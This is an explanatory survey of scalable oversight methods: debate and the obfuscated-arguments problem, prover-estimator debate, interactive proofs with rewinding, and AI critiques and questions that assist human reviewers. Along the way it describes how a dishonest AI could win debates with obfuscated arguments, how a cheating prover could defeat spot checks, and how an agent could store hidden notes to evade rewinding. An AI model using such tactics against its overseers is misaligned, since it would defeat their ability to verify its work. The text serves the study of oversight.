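In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often make arguments in which neither debater knows where the mistake is. Both know there must be one because they know the conclusion is wrong.

The simplest example uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false. But to reliably pick a false one in every round, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

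Suppose that an argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is wrong. A debater who can tell which half contains the mistake will find it after ten rounds of halving. One who has to guess each time will find it with probability

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

In the other 1,023 cases, the debate ends on a step that is correct, and the dishonest debater wins.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such an argument about almost anything. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater assumes this claim and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the argument will probably rest on several false claims, which together can support a false conclusion. The debater never needs to know which ones are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question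 they had been studying.

The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because many true conclusions need them. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument probably has a mistake somewhere, and an honest opponent would say the same about a dishonest argument, so the judge sees a complicated case and a vague objection both times. One honest physics argument had about 30 parts when less than half of it had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single part to reach the right verdict.

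The original hope for debate was that telling a deliberate lie would be harder than refuting it. That may be true, but the hope is weaker because a debater can also reach a false conclusion through claims that nobody in the debate can refute. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find any mistake, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes.

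### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the second AI's job from finding the mistake to only estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be right.

1. The first AI, called the prover, answers the question. The second, called the estimator, gives a probability for that answer.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
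3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points if the estimator's probabilities conflict with each other, or with the person's final judgement, in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if the error is in the other direction.

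Suppose that a dishonest prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, all of which would have to be true. One is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator gives the main claim 0% and each subclaim 75%. These numbers fit together, because exactly one subclaim in four is false. The prover picks one and says that 75% is too low. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.25, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.75. On average it gains

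0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average. To profit, the prover would have to know where its own mistake is.

If all four subclaims are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same numbers, an honest prover says "too low" and gains 0.25 every time. Honesty is still rewarded, but the reward shrinks as the argument grows. After five rounds of splitting there are 1,024 final steps, and the estimator can claim that one of them is wrong while giving each only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The prover then gains about 0.001, so developers might need something like a thousand debates to notice that honesty earns a higher reward.

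The method therefore works best for arguments that don't depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined verdict has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. For an argument that needs all of its 300 steps, ρ is 300. If the claim is that most of 300 trials favour a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because about a quarter of the favourable trials would have to be wrong to change the verdict.

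Under the main theorem, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, provided that it can answer its own sub-questions and that its argument is stable enough for the chosen ρ. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits its average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether it had learned to answer correctly. The method may reject an honest argument that is too sensitive, but a prover gains nothing by making a dishonest argument sensitive.

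The first version of the proof contained an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined the project later found and fixed it, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026. The result still requires the estimator to have access to the same abilities as the prover, and the bound on its computation grows eightfold with every extra subclaim. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires already knowing the right answers. The guarantee holds on average, not for every question, and assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly.

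Commenting on a summary of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the mathematics but pointed out that the method doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Developers could always avoid dishonest arguments of this kind by rejecting everything suspicious, but the difficulty was doing so without also rejecting long honest arguments. Irving agreed that the result should not change anyone's mind much about whether the problem is real. For mathematical subclaims, the paper suggests requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. It is still an open question how often people can find such evidence and tell that it is independent.

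The first attempt to train models with the method failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used two copies of a small language model with about a billion parameters, and had larger models judge the final subclaims in place of people. The prover and estimator settled into uninformative debates or strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, not just the models' small size. Their experiment can't clearly separate the two, because the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training.

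## Checking a stronger party with unpredictable questions

Debate relies on a second AI to find the first one's mistakes. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a weak questioner can sometimes check a much stronger party without such help, by asking questions that the stronger party can't predict. They call this an interactive proof. Two papers from 2026 adapt the idea to AI work that depends partly on human judgement.

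### Provers and verifiers

An interactive proof has two participants. The prover claims that some statement is true. It may be immensely capable, but nobody trusts it. The verifier has little computing power, but it can toss coins and ask the prover questions. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A protocol has to have two properties:

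- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with some small probability.

The draft textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* gives an everyday example. Marla tells Arthur she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. She turns her back while he pours the drinks into unmarked cups in a random order, then she tastes both and says which is which. They do this 50 times. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of being right every time is (1/2)^50, which is less than one in a million billion. Arthur doesn't need to taste the difference himself.

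### Proving that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots can turn one into the other. For example, a ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, and every dot has two lines, but no renaming turns the ring into the two triangles. In a graph with thousands of dots, a difference like this can be very hard to find.

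To prove that two large graphs are isomorphic, a prover can list which dot in one corresponds to which dot in the other, and the verifier can check the list. Proving that no such list exists is harder. *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) presented an interactive proof for this problem when nobody knew an efficient written one. The interactive proof repeats a short test.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
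2. It renames the dots of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.
4. The prover passes the round if it is right.

If the graphs really differ, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which. If they are the same graph under different names, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can then only guess, so it passes each round with probability 1/2. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is

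(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. The verifier only has to toss coins, rename dots and compare answers. The prover never has to explain how the graphs differ.

### Why the questions have to be unpredictable

Suppose the verifier alternates between the two graphs instead of tossing a coin. A prover that knows this can alternate its answers and pass all 20 rounds, whether or not the graphs differ. Katz (2005), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, points out more generally that a prover that can predict every question can write out all the answers in advance. Asking the questions then adds nothing to a written proof. A verifier with predictable questions can therefore only check "yes" answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a written proof that a computer can check quickly.

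Goldwasser and Sipser proved that the coin tosses don't have to stay secret. The verifier can reveal each toss as soon as it makes it, which adds at most two messages. With public tosses, the graph test relies on counting. Renaming the dots of a graph in every possible way produces a collection of graphs. If the two original graphs differ, their collections don't overlap, so together they are twice as large as they would be if the graphs were the same (after a correction for symmetrical graphs). The verifier announces a random condition that few graphs meet and asks the prover for a member of the combined collection that meets it. A larger collection is more likely to contain one, so the prover's success rate over many rounds shows whether the graphs differ.

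The prover can therefore know the question when it answers, as long as it committed to its claim before the verifier chose the question. For example, an auditor who picks receipts at random can tell the company which receipts they picked if the company has already handed in its accounts.

### The reach of interactive proofs and debate

In 1990, researchers worked out exactly which problems have interactive proofs, a result written as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with such proofs, in which a prover can convince a fast verifier that the answer is "yes". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins certain board games under perfect play.

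The proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A logical formula then becomes a polynomial, and the verifier can put in other numbers, such as 7, that have no meaning in logic. This helps because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable have equal values at no more than d points. If d is 100 and the verifier picks a number at random from a million possibilities, a prover that has given the wrong polynomial has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping detection.

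Irving and colleagues proved a matching result for debate, DEBATE = PSPACE. If both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can reach the right answer to any PSPACE problem, whereas a judge who evaluates answers directly can only handle problems in NP. This works because many hard questions have the form of a game. "White can force a win" means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until the game ends. One debater chooses White's moves, the other chooses Black's, and the judge only has to look at the final position.

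### When the task includes human judgement

By this measure, a single prover can do as much as two debaters. The two setups differ when a task includes steps that nobody can write as a formula. Suppose an AI drafts a contract with 200 clauses, and a lawyer has to judge whether each clause is fair. She will give her verdict on a clause to anyone who asks, but nobody can write down the rule she uses. Theorists call a black box like this an oracle. A result relativizes if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both consult an oracle, no matter which oracle it is.

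DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes, meaning that it still holds when everyone can consult the same oracle, such as the lawyer. The debaters narrow their dispute to one final position, and if judging it requires the lawyer's opinion of a clause, the judge can ask her. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. Its proof requires evaluating a formula with a variable set to a number such as 7, but the lawyer can only give an opinion on a clause when each fact in it is either true or false. No proof can get around this for every oracle, because IP = PSPACE is false relative to some oracles.

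In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. They point out that debate achieves this only under assumptions that may be unrealistic: the two AIs must be equally able and have the right incentives to debate, and one must be truthful. Chen and colleagues asked whether a single untrusted prover would be enough.

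A single prover can't be enough for every task. Suppose the contract is acceptable only if all 200 clauses are fair. A prover could then get a bad contract accepted by giving a false answer about just one clause, so the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about all 200. But Chen and colleagues found two kinds of task where a single prover is enough.

In one kind of task, the oracle has a strong mathematical structure, that of a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to consult it only once. Programmers can convert a database into this form, but not a human oracle such as a lawyer. In the other kind, which is more relevant to human judgement, the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same even when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To change the result, a prover has to give many false answers, and the verifier can look for them by sampling.

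### How many answers to check

Suppose that a rail company receives 10,000 letters and wants to know whether more than half of them complain about delays. An AI labels every letter and reports that 5,500 do. Here the oracle is a clerk who reads one letter at a time. For the company's conclusion to be wrong, at least 500 of the labels, or 5%, must be false. If the clerk checks t letters at random, the chance of missing every false label is at most about

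(1 − 0.05)^t

This is 32% if 22 letters are checked and 5% if 60 are. The total number of letters hardly matters, so 60 checks would work about as well for ten million letters. The share of labels that would have to be false matters much more.

| Share of answers that must be false | Checks for a 5% chance of missing them all | Checks for a chance of one in two trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 80 |
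| 5% | 59 | 555 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,828 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 28,405 |

The AI's labels save the clerk a lot of reading, because one false label is enough to show that the AI's record is wrong. Without the labels, she would need a sample of roughly 1,000 letters to distinguish a share of 55% from a share of 50% with 95% reliability, since each letter would be only weak evidence about the overall share.

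But the AI must settle on all its labels before it learns which letters the clerk will check. If it announces only the total of 5,500, it can then give the true label for each of the 60 letters she asks about and pass every check, even if the total is false.

One solution is for the AI to hand over all the labels first. This works for 10,000 letters, but a computation with billions of steps would produce a record too long for the verifier to read. In Chen and colleagues' most efficient method for robust tasks, the prover instead sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its record. If the prover later changes an entry, the record will no longer match the fingerprint. The verifier then needs about 2/ε spot checks, or 40 when ε is 5%. This method is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Their methods without cryptography are secure against any prover but require much more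 work from the verifier.

### Restoring the AI before each question

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues proposed a different way to hold the prover to its answers, which they call a rewindable interactive proof. An overseer who runs an AI on their own computers can save its complete state and restore it later. The method works roughly as follows.

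1. The AI carries out the whole computation. It records every question for the oracle, the answer it claims the oracle would give, and every intermediate result.
2. It converts this record into a longer code, in which changing any entry would change many symbols. It doesn't send the code to the verifier.
3. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks for one symbol of the code, restores the state and asks for another.
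4. From a small number of symbols, the verifier checks that the recorded answers really lead to the claimed result.
5. The verifier picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers in the same way, and puts those questions to the oracle itself. It accepts the result only if every answer matches.

The full protocol has several rounds, and the verifier always returns the AI to the moment when it settled the part of the record being checked. Each restoration puts the AI in the same state as before the previous question, so its answer about letter 803 can't depend on whether the verifier has already asked about letter 17. The answers it would give to all possible questions therefore form a single fixed record, even if the AI never writes that record out. If the total is false, this record must either contain many false labels, which the spot checks are likely to find,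 or fail to add up to the claimed total, which step 4 is likely to reveal.

Barnes and colleagues had used a similar idea in debates, where the honest debater could cross-examine a saved copy of the opponent. The new method has the verifier ask the questions, so it doesn't need an honest debater.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies to any robust computation described exactly as a circuit, a diagram of simple logical steps and calls to the oracle. Let S be the number of steps, n the length of the input and m the length of the output. The bounds below leave out constant factors and factors that grow slowly with the size of the computation.

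| | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Verifier's preparation, once for each circuit | n + m + S |
| Verifier's work on each input | n + m + 1/ε |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | 1/ε |
| Prover's work on each input | n + m + S + 1/ε |

An honest prover always succeeds. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power it has. This limit is the sum of a 1/12 chance that the check on the record fails, a 1/12 chance that the verifier recovers an entry wrongly, and a 1/6 chance that the spot checks miss every false answer. To keep the last of these to 1/6, the verifier makes (ln 6)/ε spot checks, or about 1.8/ε, which is 36 when ε is 5%. A one-in-three chance is too high for most purposes, but the verifier can repeat the protocol and accept only if the prover succeeds every time. After 26 repetitions, a cheating prover's chance of being accepted is below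 one in a trillion.

Once the preparation is done, the verifier's work doesn't depend on the number of steps, unlike in earlier methods without cryptography. Guan and colleagues also see an advantage in avoiding cryptography, since AI is putting its assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered proofs from October 2026 against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. They also cite a method that builds on those proofs to solve more quickly a problem on which many encryption systems rely. Neither result affects the rewinding theorem, which doesn't assume that any problem is hard for the prover.

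### Two experiments

The oracle in the first experiment was a program like the judge in the 2018 debate paper, which guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. For each image, Guan and colleagues chose many random sets of six pixels. The computation queried the program on whether each set came from, say, a 5, and returned "yes" if more than half the answers were "yes".

The number of questions in the computation ranged from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million. At every size, the verifier asked the oracle a median of 74 to 80 questions, typically 76. For the largest computation, this was about 840,000 times fewer than doing the computation directly would require. The number stayed almost constant because the robustness stayed at about 30%. It is close to the 80 in the table above because the target chance of accepting a false result was roughly one in a trillion.

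The savings in time were smaller. For the smallest computation, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as direct calculation. The two took about the same time when direct calculation needed around seven million questions, and at 67 million the verifier took about an eighth as long. For the larger computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct calculation. The method might compare better in practice, because each question to the oracle in these tests was only a lookup in a table of stored answers. If each question took a lawyer ten minutes, asking 76 questions instead of 67 million would matter far more than the extra computing time.

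The second experiment compared rewinding with cryptography on a task that had no oracle. Flock is a fast system for proving that a computer has correctly calculated many digital fingerprints with the BLAKE3 function. Guan and colleagues replaced Flock's cryptographic commitments with rewinding. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 in the largest test. Some of the gain came from a lower security target, which was possible because a prover that the verifier controls gets only one attempt per run, while someone attacking Flock can keep trying in private until a false proof works.

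These experiments show that the method is practical to run, but not that it can supervise a language model. Neither experiment used one, and the only human judgement was in labelling the digits. The provers in the first experiment were honest, so the evidence that a cheating prover would fail is the mathematical proof. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, by sampling about 76 sets of pixels. This would have worked because the margins were large. The prover is more useful when the margin is small, as with the letters, or when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the rail company's AI might use the letters to find the ten worst stations and then read the staff reports from those stations.

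### When the AI can keep notes

The guarantee fails if the AI can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore. An AI agent with access to files could write down that the verifier has asked about letter 17, then read the note after the verifier restores its state. It could also leave a note for another agent on a message board like the one used by the swarm that METR investigated.

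An overseer could prevent this by running the AI on an isolated machine and restoring the whole machine each time, including the source of its random choices. This is practical for an AI that only reads documents and answers questions. It is much harder for an agent that sends emails or changes a live database, because nobody can restore the outside world. The theorem also ignores the work of saving and restoring, although the protocol restores the model before every question and each restoration of a large model means copying a lot of data.

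### Whether real tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers isn't very reliable. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

This argument works well for conclusions about totals and averages, but many safety questions are about a single fault. Suppose one of the contract's 200 clauses would ruin the buyer. If the company asks five lawyers about every clause, it has 1,000 answers, and a dishonest AI has to falsify only three of them to give that clause a majority of favorable answers. That is 0.3% of the answers, compared with 0.5% if one lawyer reviewed each clause. Redundancy protects against scattered human mistakes, but it doesn't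 make a hidden fault easier to find by sampling.

The overseer also has to know how robust the task is. With the letters, the overseer can work this out from the AI's own labels, because a claimed share of 55% is five points above half. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate the robustness exactly, and they kept only images with a robustness of at least 12.5% in the smallest computation. For a long chain of research findings, perhaps nobody can say how many would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. One open question that Chen and colleagues list is which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

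### Describing the task and trusting the judge

The verifier needs an exact description of the computation, including which questions go to the oracle and how the answers combine. A fixed tree of sub-questions, like those in decomposition, could provide one. But nobody can write out the steps for much of what people want from advanced AI, such as a sound research plan. Chen and colleagues leave this case open too. If the description is wrong, the protocol would confirm a correct answer to a question other than the intended one, just as Lean can confirm a theorem that nobody meant to state.

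The theory also treats the oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. People aren't like this. Suppose that the rail company's AI is honest, but that the clerk would disagree with it about 3% of the letters because they are ambiguous. The chance that she agrees with all 60 labels she checks is

0.97^60 ≈ 0.16

so the honest AI would fail about 84% of the time. The company could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to distinguish ordinary disagreement from cheating.

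A clerk who is too trusting causes the opposite problem. If 5% of the labels are false but she notices only half of the false ones she checks, the chance that 60 checks reveal nothing rises from about 5% to about 22%. If the AI can choose false labels that she will always accept, more checks won't help. The method reduces the number of human judgements that oversight requires but, like debate, it doesn't improve those judgements.

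### Rewinding or debate

Debate works better when the outcome depends on one fault and one of the AIs is truthful. A truthful opponent that has read the contract can point to the ruinous clause, and the judge can settle the matter by asking the lawyer one question. Random checks would probably miss the clause unless they covered most of the contract.

Rewinding is better suited to robust tasks when no AI can be trusted. In most proposals, the debaters are copies of one model, so if that model tries to mislead the judge rather than win, there may be no truthful side. Guan and colleagues argue that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any AI. The spot checks require only the overseer to be honest, and no one has to know where the false answers are.

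Neither method deals well with the long arguments that caused earlier debates to fail, in which one of 1,024 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which. An overseer who checked 60 of those steps at random would have about a 6% chance of finding the mistake. Prover-estimator debate avoids rewarding such arguments, but it too needs something close to robustness.

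## AI critiques and AI questions as help for a human reviewer

Debates and random checks still rely on a person to judge some small piece of work. Another AI can help that person by pointing out a flaw or by asking a question that prompts them to look for one.

Suppose a pharmacist is checking an AI-written leaflet about a fever medicine for children. A second AI could offer a critique, telling her that paragraph 3 gives the adult dose, or it could ask her whether the dose in paragraph 3 is right for a four-year-old. The critique is quicker to use, but she might accept it without looking at the packet. The question doesn't state an answer, so she has to look for one, and it helps only if she can find it.

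### An early test of written critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested model-written critiques as an aid for people looking for flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People listed as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Half of them saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any with a click. In one example from the project, a summary gave a medieval kingdom as a story's setting, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

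People with this help listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone, and rated these summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6.

These figures could also mean that people accepted bad critiques. To check this, the team had some people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and record what it was. Reviewers with help found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. The people who had hidden the flaws also judged whether each reviewer's critiques were valid. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but the share that was valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it). This implies that the number of invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

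The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws, but did not make them better at rejecting false ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was fairly easy, since it took people at most about ten minutes. Help may matter more on harder work, but people would also find it harder to tell whether a critique was right.

### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't state

A model may be able to identify a bad answer without being able to explain why it is bad. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap.

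1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. It scores each answer for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one that looks better.
3. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
4. The researchers compare the quality of the answers kept in steps 2 and 3.

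If choosing answers by the scores gives better answers than choosing by the critiques, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey. This was true for summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. On addition problems and a multiple-choice reading test, choosing by the critiques gave better answers.

A gap can exist without the model hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a writing style that often goes with flawed summaries, without identifying any particular flaw. In either case, a reviewer who sees only critiques wouldn't learn that the model rates the summary poorly. One partial remedy is to show the reviewer the model's score too, since a poor score with no convincing critique is a reason to look more closely.

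### CriticGPT

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. When a critic is trained with human ratings, the raters may not be able to tell a correct critique from a plausible one, a problem that affects all of RLHF. The team therefore planted bugs in the code, so that raters could check the critiques against known errors.

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it.
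2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractors ranked the critiques. Since they knew about at least one real bug, they could see which critiques had caught it.
4. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

Contractors agreed more often on which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse.

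CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

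More comments also brought more mistakes, and the critics that found the most bugs tended to invent the most. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. These reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing bad criticism.

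The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and 24% of the time found a flaw serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated answers that the first rater had called flawless without seeing a critique, they lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of this difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

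Most of the code was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also warn that critics could introduce biases of their own. If every rater reads the same critic, a mistake the critic makes regularly may end up in all of their ratings.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

More recent models have reviewed much longer work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Several of the scientists praised the AI reviewers for reading the authors' code as well as the text. One AI reviewer found that a program might not detect a certain kind of genetic data the way the paper described. Another scientist thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviewers were better only at checking the code.

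The AI reviewers found problems that people had missed, but they often repeated each other's points and were too critical of minor matters. From this and related work, *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) concludes that the hard part is now deciding which criticisms are justified, rather than producing them. For example, an AI reviewer might claim that a study tested its model on training data, when the paper clearly documents that the training and test data were separate. An editor has to read the relevant pages to dismiss the claim, so an overseer who receives 40 such claims about one paper may be no better off than one who receives none.

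### The same content as a question

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn an explanation into a question. A system might tell a doctor that a patient has flu and give the patient's headache as the reason. It could instead ask whether the headache is enough to conclude that the patient has flu, which leaves the conclusion to the doctor.

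In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically sound. Some received no help, some received explanations from an AI that was always correct, and others received the same kind of content phrased as questions. The group given questions was significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either other group. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to consult more sources before deciding.

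Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the statements, which claimed that government action can never bring about equality of opportunity, on the grounds that Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended in repeal. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill showed that no other government action could succeed. This question nearly states the flaw, and the reader needs no outside information to answer it. The pharmacist, however, can answer the question about the dose only if she knows the right dose or looks it up.

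The reported benefit was in catching flawed statements. Someone who became more suspicious of every statement would also catch more flawed ones, but would wrongly reject more sound ones. Since the AI was always correct, the experiment can't show how people respond to a question that points to the wrong place.

### Questions instead of recommendations

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested a more elaborate form of questioning with 402 people. Participants predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price and chose the facts that supported their answer. The AI then questioned their reasons but never revealed its own prediction. For example, it might ask how much their confidence would change if they also considered the size of the living area. After they replied, it told them how this fact changed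 its own confidence in their answer, and what past sales suggested.

Other participants worked alone, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, or saw evidence for and against each price. The last two groups were more accurate than people working alone. The accuracy of the group that was asked questions did not differ significantly from that of any other group.

| | AI's prediction shown | AI's questions |
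|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Tian and colleagues describe the first row as a reduction in over-reliance. But the group that the AI questioned had no prediction to copy, so some of the reduction may have come from hiding the prediction rather than from the questions.

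These percentages also show what the reduction cost. Each person judged ten houses with the AI's help, and its prediction was right for eight of them. Compared with people who saw the prediction, the average person in the questioned group avoided

2 × (0.670 − 0.543) ≈ 0.25

wrong predictions, but missed

8 × (0.281 − 0.202) ≈ 0.63

right ones. The exchange is worthwhile only if following a wrong prediction does at least two and a half times as much harm as missing a right one. This might be true of approving a dangerous drug, but probably not of guessing house prices.

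The questions did not make people better at judging houses later without help. Of the 102 people who gave a usable answer about their preference, 75 would rather have had a plain recommendation. Some complained of too much information, and one said the system made them doubt their own answers more. People who knew the AI technology or the housing market well seemed to benefit most, although these results come from comparing many subgroups.

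Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, asked six spine specialists about a tool for choosing back-pain treatments. The tool showed how well each treatment was likely to work, along with questions such as whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant. The specialists generally did not expect the questions to help them reflect, because they already considered some of the factors routinely and thought others were unimportant. They thought the questions might help beginners, or serve as reminders at the end of a long day. Six interviews can't show whether the questions would change any decisions, but they suggest that a question must concern something an expert would otherwise overlook to be useful to that expert.

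*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research in which people engaged with prompts to think for themselves only when they felt able to, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This kind of prompt had also worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where non-expert reviewers need the most help with work that is beyond them.

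### What happens to the reviewer's own skill

A reviewer who depends on AI help may become worse at noticing when that help is wrong. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but by the fourth week accuracy on the new items had fallen by about 15 points. People had become worse at spotting fake items, while their accuracy on real ones stayed about the same.

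MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people tended to do worse alone after conversations in which the chatbot gave the answer straight away, and better after it asked focused questions. This is only a correlation, since a chatbot may ask more questions of people who are already thinking the problem through and might have done better anyway. Danry told MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, that the choice between telling and asking is a trade-off between speed and effort.

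### How a question can mislead

Unlike a critique, a question makes no claim, but it still directs the reviewer's attention and can lead them away from an error. If the pharmacist has time to check five of the leaflet's 20 paragraphs and picks them at random, she has a 25% chance of checking the one with the wrong dose. If she spends that time on five AI questions about other paragraphs, she has no chance of checking it, even if every question is sensible and every answer reassuring.

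*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found signs in a small trial that a detailed AI critique also influences which problems human supervisors consider. Tian and colleagues make a similar point about earlier question-asking systems, which usually follow the AI's own reasoning and so steer people's thinking along the same lines. This may partly explain why GPT-4's research questions didn't help the freelancers in the earlier sandwiching study.

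Questions can also take something for granted. If an AI asks why paragraph 3 gives the adult dose, the pharmacist may start looking for a reason before checking that it does. This is the reverse of the risk people run when they ask an assistant loaded questions. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions for doctors, a few of the questions referred to facts that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A busy doctor might assume that somebody had measured them.

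Even a helpful question can draw attention away from another flaw. The statement about the Equality Bill was factually wrong as well as illogical. Parliament passed the bill, and the resulting Equality Act was still in force when the study appeared. The AI asked whether one failure proves a general rule, which makes it easy for the reader to accept that the bill failed. This did no harm in a test of logic, but a fact-checker who followed the question could reject the argument and still believe that Britain had repealed the law.

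### Persuasive explanations for false claims

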